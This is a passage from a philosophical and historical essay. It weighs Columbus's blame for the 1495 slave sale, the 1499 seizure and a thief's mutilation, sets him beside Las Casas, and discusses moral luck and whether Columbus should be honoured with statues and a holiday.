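Defenders such as Carol Delaney stress that Columbus told his men to treat the islanders well, and blame much of the cruelty on settlers who disobeyed him. The revolt makes this plausible for some of the cruelty. The killing also continued after Columbus had gone. His companion Diego Méndez recorded that in 1503 Nicolás de Ovando, the second governor after him, hanged or burned 84 caciques. But Columbus himself wrote the proposal to sell 4,000 people and the instructions to Margarit. Samuel Eliot Morison, who admired Columbus's seamanship more than almost any other biographer did, concluded that the cruel policy Columbus began and his successors continued had ended in genocide.

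The sharpest disagreement is over how unusual Columbus was. Rojas Donat argues that he did what Portuguese and Spanish captains had been doing for decades, while Jacoby and Levy count it against him that his contemporaries were appalled. The contemporaries who testified in 1500 were appalled, but mostly by what he did to Spaniards. Only Pérez complained in general terms about the treatment of the islanders, and he claimed that the other settlers had looked after theirs better, which Varela does not believe. The settlers' anger is therefore good evidence that Columbus was a harsh governor even by the standards of 1500, but poor evidence that the people around him thought slavery was wrong. The monarchs' hesitation in 1495 and the protests over the Canaries are better evidence on that question.

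## Columbus judged beside Las Casas

The settlers who testified against Columbus in 1500 said little about the Taíno. About ten years later, a few Spaniards on Hispaniola began to condemn the forced labour the colony depended on. The most famous of them, Bartolomé de las Casas, had lived off that labour himself. Columbus's critics cite Las Casas as proof that a man of that time could see that forced labour was wrong.

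Columbus's defenders also cite Las Casas. In *History of the Indies Book I of III*, a report for Philadelphia's city council, Petrone (2018) collects passages in which Las Casas calls Columbus kind, courageous and pious, and blames the cruelty on Columbus's enemies. Petrone also wrongly says that Las Casas arrived while Columbus governed the island; he came two years after Columbus lost his post. Las Casas did admire Columbus, and calls him the first apostle of the Indies in his *Historia de las Indias*. But he also recorded the slaving in that book and thought it unjust.

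### From colonist to critic

Las Casas grew up in Seville. His father sailed with Columbus in 1493, and Las Casas followed in 1502. He became a priest in 1510, the first ordained in the Americas according to PBS's *All the World is Human*, and he continued to use Taíno labourers.

In December 1511, Antonio de Montesinos, a Dominican friar, gave a sermon to the leading settlers of Santo Domingo. The friars had made sure to invite the governor, Columbus's son Diego. According to Las Casas's account, *The Cry of Montesinos*, the other friars had signed the text of the sermon. Montesinos told the congregation they were all living in mortal sin. "By what right, and by what justice," he asked, did they keep the islanders in such bondage? "Are these not men?" The sermon stunned many listeners and made others defiant. A few felt some guilt, but Las Casas says none of them changed their ways.

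The translator of this account calls Las Casas an eyewitness, though he may only have heard about the sermon from others. Either way, he kept his labourers. He took part in the conquest of Cuba and received an *encomienda* there, a grant of islanders who had to work for him. *Prophet and Apostle* reports that his conscience began to trouble him when a Dominican confessor refused him absolution. In 1514, while preparing a sermon for Whitsun or, in some versions, Easter, he came across a verse in the biblical book of Ecclesiasticus, which *Thoughts on Bartolome de las Casas OP* quotes as "The sacrifice of an offering unjustly acquired is a mockery." He gave up his labourers and began to preach against the *encomienda* system.

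Las Casas campaigned for the rest of his life. The introduction to *Bartolomé de las Casas on Spanish Treatment of the Indians* gives him much of the credit for the New Laws of 1542, in which Spain banned the enslavement of native peoples. But MacNutt (1909), in *Bartholomew de Las Casas; his life, apostolate, and writings*, stresses that the Dominicans spoke out before Las Casas did, and describes his earlier years in the colony as "moral lethargy".

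### His proposal to import Africans

Las Casas also helped to enslave other people. In a 1516 letter, which Mendez Alonzo (2015) discusses in *From Slave Driver to Abolitionist*, he suggested bringing Black and white slaves from Castile to replace the Taíno. In a passage translated as *How the slave trade from Africa to the Americas began*, he writes that some settlers later promised to free their Taíno labourers if he got them permission to import a dozen Black slaves. He persuaded the king, whose council set the number at 4,000 for four islands. The Taíno never got their freedom, and Las Casas later estimated that ships had brought more than 100,000 Africans to Spanish America.

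Las Casas encouraged this trade but did not start it. Royal instructions of 1501, reproduced in the CUNY Dominican Studies Institute's *About not allowing converts or heretics, Moors and Jews*, already let colonists bring Black slaves who had been born under Christian masters. He later decided that enslaving Africans was as unjust as enslaving the Taíno. He had believed that the Africans were lawful captives, and he judged himself guilty of carelessness for not finding out whether they were. He feared that neither his ignorance nor his good intentions would excuse him before God.

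Las Casas therefore had a moral blind spot of his own. MacNutt explains that Black slaves were such a familiar sight in Seville that Las Casas had never properly considered how they came to be there. By 1516 he had less excuse than most people for not asking, because he had spent two years telling colonists they had no right to the people they held.

Las Casas was gentler with Columbus. He wrote that if the learned men who advised the monarchs could not see that slaving was unjust, it was no wonder that an unlettered sailor could not. By "unlettered" he presumably meant that Columbus had no training in law or theology, since he praises Columbus's Latin elsewhere. This is close to Rosen's excuse for the Hittite lord, that the lord took as much care over his beliefs as anyone could expect.

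But Columbus was better placed than Las Casas to discover his mistake. Las Casas relied on other people's accounts of wars in West Africa, which he had never seen. Columbus was running the war in which his men took their captives, so he knew far more about who had started it and why.

### What the comparison proves

Las Casas and the Dominicans show that people from Columbus's society could see it was wrong to enslave the Taíno. They had grown up with the same religion and under the same monarchs as Columbus. They needed no new ideas, since they argued from the Bible and from the belief that islanders had souls. Columbus knew these teachings well. Las Casas says Columbus fasted strictly and recited the daily prayers of the clergy.

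It is harder to show that Columbus should have seen it. He lost his post in 1500 and died in 1506, four years before the first Dominicans reached the island. As far as we know, nobody preached to him as Montesinos preached to the settlers, and no confessor refused him absolution. Las Casas lived in the colony for nine years before that sermon and kept his labourers for more than two years after it. If Las Casas needed so much prompting, it seems harsh to expect Columbus to have reached the same conclusion on his own by February 1495.

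In *Moral Luck and Dilemmas of Judgment*, the educational organisation Facing History and Ourselves describes a common test, which is whether anybody at the time knew better. There were abolitionists in the 1850s, for example, so people then could recognise the evil of slavery. But an insight possible for one person may be too much to expect of another. Rosen thought that an ancient slaveholder would have needed moral genius to see that slavery was wrong.

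The Dominicans probably weren't moral geniuses. They had studied theology, but they were also newcomers who owned no mines and held no labourers, so they could condemn the system without losing income. This suggests that self-interest kept many settlers from seeing the wrong. Las Casas thought so too, writing in *A Short Account of the Destruction of the Indies* that the colonists killed out of greed, and that greed and ambition had numbed them to others' suffering. If he is right, the settlers are closer to Mason and Wilson's arrogant or lazy wrongdoers, whose ignorance comes from a vice, than to an innocent man who has never been told that what he does is wrong.

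The comparison with Las Casas doesn't refute determinism. The two men had different parents, training and work, and only Las Casas met a friar who refused to absolve him. If determinism is true, those differences led Las Casas to free his labourers and Columbus to sell his captives. Las Casas's life can't show that Columbus could have acted differently given exactly the same past. For that, we would need to see Columbus himself, in the same state, do something else.

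The comparison is more useful to compatibilists, who want to know whether a person could respond to reasons. Las Casas shows that an ordinary colonist could give up his labourers once someone put the reasons to him forcefully enough. Columbus may have had the same ability without ever having to use it.

### Circumstantial luck

In his essay "Moral Luck", the philosopher Thomas Nagel (not the Ernest Nagel who answered Berlin) called this kind of difference circumstantial luck, meaning luck in the situations that test a person. He imagines an officer in a Nazi concentration camp who would have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never taken power, and a man who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 but would have become such an officer if he had stayed. We blame the officer and not the emigrant, although neither chose what his country would become.

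Nagel thought two of our convictions conflict here. We believe people are not to blame for what they can't control, but we also judge them for what they actually do, which depends on circumstances they can't control. He did not think anyone had reconciled the two.

Columbus faced a severe test. He had promised the monarchs gold and found little of it. He commanded armed men among a population that could not easily resist, and the nearest person who could overrule him was an ocean away. Other captains might have behaved just as badly in his place. Las Casas was luckier, because he met people who told him he was doing wrong.

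The philosopher Peter Levine, quoted by Facing History and Ourselves, says that if he had been born a non-Jewish German in 1910, he would probably have been a Nazi supporter by 1939, "because most were." Similarly, by Las Casas's account, nobody in the Santo Domingo congregation changed after hearing Montesinos, so a modern reader who had grown up as one of those settlers would probably not have changed either.

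That should make us more modest about our own characters. It may only show that we would have been guilty too, so it doesn't show that the settlers were innocent. Michael Zimmerman, another philosopher who has written about moral luck, accepts something like this. He thinks someone who would freely have committed a crime, but never had the opportunity, can be as blameworthy as the person who committed it, although there is no crime to blame him for.

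On Zimmerman's view, luck cannot make one person guiltier than another. But then most of us would be to blame for what we would have done in lives we never led, and nobody could ever know how much. Responsibility sceptics avoid this conclusion by denying that anyone deserves blame. They argue that if luck in our circumstances cannot make us deserve blame, luck in our characters cannot either. Someone who finds both conclusions unbelievable can hold that people are to blame only for what they actually do, and accept that some people are unlucky to have been tested.

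### Selling the captives of 1495

It is easier to judge particular acts than Columbus as a whole, because his excuses are better for some acts than for others. Two of the theories apply to all three acts below at once. The responsibility sceptic thinks Columbus does not deserve to suffer for any of them, whatever he knew. The sceptic can still say that the acts were terrible for the victims, and can approve of the monarchs removing him from office, since that protected other people. The compatibilist thinks Columbus had enough control over each act to be open to blame, because he was healthy and free and could change his plans when he saw a reason to. So for the compatibilist, whether he is to blame depends mainly on what he knew.

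There is very good evidence that Columbus shipped about 500 captives to Spain for sale in February 1495, and that his men had taken them while putting down resistance to Spanish rule.

The best-known defence is in Washington Irving's nineteenth-century biography, *The life and voyages of Christopher Colombus. Volume 2*. Irving calls the slaving a stain on Columbus's name but pleads "the customs of the times". Spaniards and Portuguese already traded in African slaves, and leading theologians approved of enslaving non-Christians who rejected the faith. When King Ferdinand captured the Muslim city of Málaga, he enslaved 11,000 people, including women and children, though some had paid half their ransom. Irving says he offers these facts to reduce Columbus's guilt, not to remove it.

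This is strong evidence that slavery seemed normal to Columbus, but Málaga is an imperfect precedent. The city belonged to the kingdom of Granada, which had been at war with Castile, so its people could at least count as enemies captured in war. The Taíno had never attacked Spain, and some theologians held that Christians had no right to conquer people who had done them no harm.

On Rosen's view, Columbus is to blame only if we can trace the act back to something he knew was wrong. Perhaps he knew that the law required a just war and that he did not have one. But he may have sincerely believed that any armed resistance to Christians justified enslaving those who resisted. He never admitted to doubts, so Rosen would probably say we can't be confident he is to blame.

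On the quality-of-will view, it matters more that Columbus knew what he was doing to the islanders. He had described them as gentle and generous, and he knew he was taking them from their homes forever. He later said they would become Christians, which would show some concern for them if he meant it. But witnesses in 1500 accused him of keeping islanders from baptism, and in 1495 he let settlers take any captives who did not fit on the ships. He seems to have cared very little what happened to them, so he is to blame.

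Fricker's view falls between these two. She would not blame Columbus for sharing the ordinary belief that it was permissible to enslave prisoners of war. But the thinking of 1495 did not permit enslaving people who had not fought an unjust war against him, just as the thinking of the schoolmaster's day did not permit caning a boy who had done nothing. Fricker could therefore excuse Columbus for accepting slavery and still blame him if he knew that the captives had not fought such a war.

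The date matters to all these judgements of blame. In February 1495 Columbus could not have known of the doubts the monarchs raised that April, but he probably knew of them by 1498, when he proposed selling thousands more. Rosen and Fricker would both find the 1498 plan much harder to excuse.

### Seizing protected people in 1499

According to Rodrigo Manzorro, the cacique and more than 300 dependants whom Columbus seized in 1499 were neither rebels nor prisoners of war, and an official had promised them safety in the king's name.

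If this is true, the customs of his time do not excuse Columbus, because they required people to keep such promises. On Fricker's view, he is to blame because he violated a rule that everyone around him accepted. He is also to blame on the quality-of-will view, because he took advantage of people who had trusted the Spaniards. Compatibilists can agree with both views, since he had control and nothing in Manzorro's account suggests that he misunderstood what he was doing.

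Even Rosen would probably blame him, because people who break a promise of safety commonly know that they are doing wrong. Columbus might have persuaded himself that the official had no authority to make the promise, or that the cacique had broken some condition of it. Rosen would still have his general doubts about whether we can know what a wrongdoer believed, but he would have less reason for doubt here than in the case of the captives of 1495.

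We have only Manzorro's word for the story. If the official never made the promise, or if Columbus didn't know about it, this case is like the one in 1495. It would still be worse if Manzorro was right that there had been no fighting, because Columbus could not then have believed he was taking prisoners in a just war.

### Mutilating a hungry thief

Luquitas stole wheat because he was hungry. Pleas for mercy saved him from a death sentence, and the judges had his nose and ears cut off instead.

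Columbus's best defence is necessity rather than ignorance. The colony was starving, and if he had let people steal grain, there might soon have been none left to share out. European courts also mutilated thieves, so the punishment would not have seemed unheard of. On Rosen's view, a governor who sincerely believed he had to be this severe may have an excuse, unless he ignored his own doubts. The pleas for mercy gave Columbus a reason to reconsider, but he may have thought he was being merciful enough by sparing the man's life.

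Fricker would probably blame Columbus. People in the colony could see that the penalty was excessive, and one magistrate had refused to sign a death sentence against two men for selling bread. Thomas Aquinas had also taught, in the thirteenth century, that a person who takes food in desperate need is not really stealing. So a devout Catholic governor did not need exceptional insight to see that hunger should count in a thief's favour.

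On the quality-of-will view, whether Columbus is to blame depends on why he wanted the punishment. Someone who rationed food fairly might punish theft harshly out of concern for keeping others alive. But if the witnesses were right that supplies rotted while men starved, and that Columbus later sold provisions at high prices, he was protecting his control of the food more than the hungry, and he is to blame. Compatibilists could agree, since nothing suggests that panic or illness had overcome his judgement.

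This assumes that Columbus approved the sentence. If his brother or the judges imposed it without him, he is to blame at most for putting them in charge and failing to restrain them.

### Where the verdicts agree

| | Selling captives, 1495 | Seizing protected people, 1499 | Mutilating the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility sceptic | Deserves no blame | Deserves no blame | Deserves no blame |
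| Compatibilist | Had control, so blame depends on what he knew | To blame | Probably to blame |
| Rosen | Probably excused | Probably to blame | Uncertain |
| Quality of will | To blame | To blame | Probably to blame |
| Fricker | Excused for accepting slavery, but not for knowingly enslaving people outside the accepted rules | To blame | Probably to blame |
| Fact that could change the verdict | Evidence of what he believed about the war, or that he had heard objections | Evidence that nobody promised safety, or that he didn't know of the promise | Evidence that he played no part in the sentence, or that the colony had no other way to protect its food |

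The theories agree most about Columbus's act in 1499, for which everyone except the sceptic would probably blame him, but the evidence for that act is the weakest. They disagree most about his sale of captives in 1495, though nobody doubts that it happened. A critic who wants to convince as many people as possible might therefore do better with the proposal of 1498. It survives in a copy of Columbus's own letter, and he wrote it after he had probably learned that the monarchs had doubts.

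The sceptic thinks Columbus deserves no blame even if he knew what he was doing, so the facts in the last row don't affect that judgement. They could affect what the sceptic would have wanted the monarchs to do. A governor who sincerely misunderstood the law might need only clear instructions, while one who knowingly broke promises of safety should not govern.

On all five views, we can say that these acts were bad and that the captives had every reason to resist. On four of them, we can also call the acts wrong without much difficulty. The sceptic can call them wrong only by answering the argument from "ought implies can", perhaps by using the compatibilist's sense of "can".

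### Who should be honoured

People who agree about how far Columbus was to blame could still disagree about whether to honour him. In 2026 President Donald Trump installed a 13-foot statue of Columbus beside the White House. Diamond and George (2026), in *Inside Prez's push to bring Christopher Columbus to the White House*, report that it is a replica of one that protesters in Baltimore pulled down and threw into the harbour on 4 July 2020. Local Italian Americans recovered the pieces and organised the reconstruction.

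Trump called Columbus "the original American hero" in his 2025 proclamation, printed in the Federal Register as *Columbus Day, 2025* (2025). He praised Columbus's "faith, courage, perseverance, and virtue" and said Americans "follow his example". In the 2026 proclamation, he credited Columbus's voyage with setting in motion the forces that led to "the miracle of July 4, 1776", according to The Catholic Herald's *Trump honours Christopher Columbus as a hero of the Christian faith* (2026).

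Many Italian Americans have a different reason for honouring him. In 1891 a mob in New Orleans lynched eleven men of Italian origin, and the next year President Benjamin Harrison proclaimed a national celebration of the 400th anniversary of Columbus's voyage. Basil Russo, who leads a group of Italian American organisations, told Diamond and George that Columbus came to symbolise the hope that American society would accept Italians as it had accepted him. People can value the statues for this reason without believing Columbus governed well.

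There is also a case for Indigenous Peoples' Day that does not depend on blaming Columbus. WYSU (2025) reports that its supporters want to recognise Native land and the contributions of Native Americans. The peoples of the Americas suffered enormous losses after 1492, and their descendants would have good reason to want a day of remembrance even if every death had come from a disease no one could have foreseen.

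It is harder to decide whether Indigenous Peoples' Day should fall on the same day as Columbus Day. President Joe Biden issued proclamations for both holidays each October from 2021, according to Native News Online (2025). Russo found this upsetting and said Native Americans "can have any day they choose — except Columbus Day." Another date would work as well if the aim were only to celebrate Native peoples, but many supporters also want to change how Americans remember Columbus's arrival, and the date matters for that. Sharing the day might serve both groups, though each would have to accept that the other remembers 1492 differently.

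Proving that Columbus could not have known better would answer an accusation, but it would not show that he deserves a statue. Suppose a ship's doctor carries plague into a port without any way of knowing he is infected. He has done nothing wrong, but the town has no reason to put up a monument to him. Similarly, Rosen excuses the Hittite lord, but that gives us no reason to honour the lord.

Blaming someone does not always rule out honouring him. People can honour Jefferson for his work for religious freedom while condemning his slaveholding, provided the monument does not hide it. A city could likewise honour Columbus's seamanship, which was remarkable. Praising his "virtue" is harder to defend, because that is a claim about his character in general, and his treatment of the islanders is part of the evidence.

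The claim about 1776 has a different weakness, which is that Columbus neither intended nor foresaw the United States. His defenders rightly refuse to blame him for the epidemics, which he also could not have predicted, so it is hard to see why he should get credit for distant results like this one. They could say that the statue marks the importance of the voyage rather than his merit, but the proclamations call him a hero.

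Sceptics, who think nobody deserves a statue, have to ask what people learn from a monument, whom it comforts or insults, and whether a different one would do more good. Other people should ask these questions too, because a statue affects the people who live with it, whatever its subject deserved.

The same questions arise for Las Casas. A city might honour him for giving up his labourers and for spending decades defending the people he had once exploited. The descendants of enslaved Africans could fairly ask that the inscription also mention that he helped the colonists get permission to import 4,000 people.
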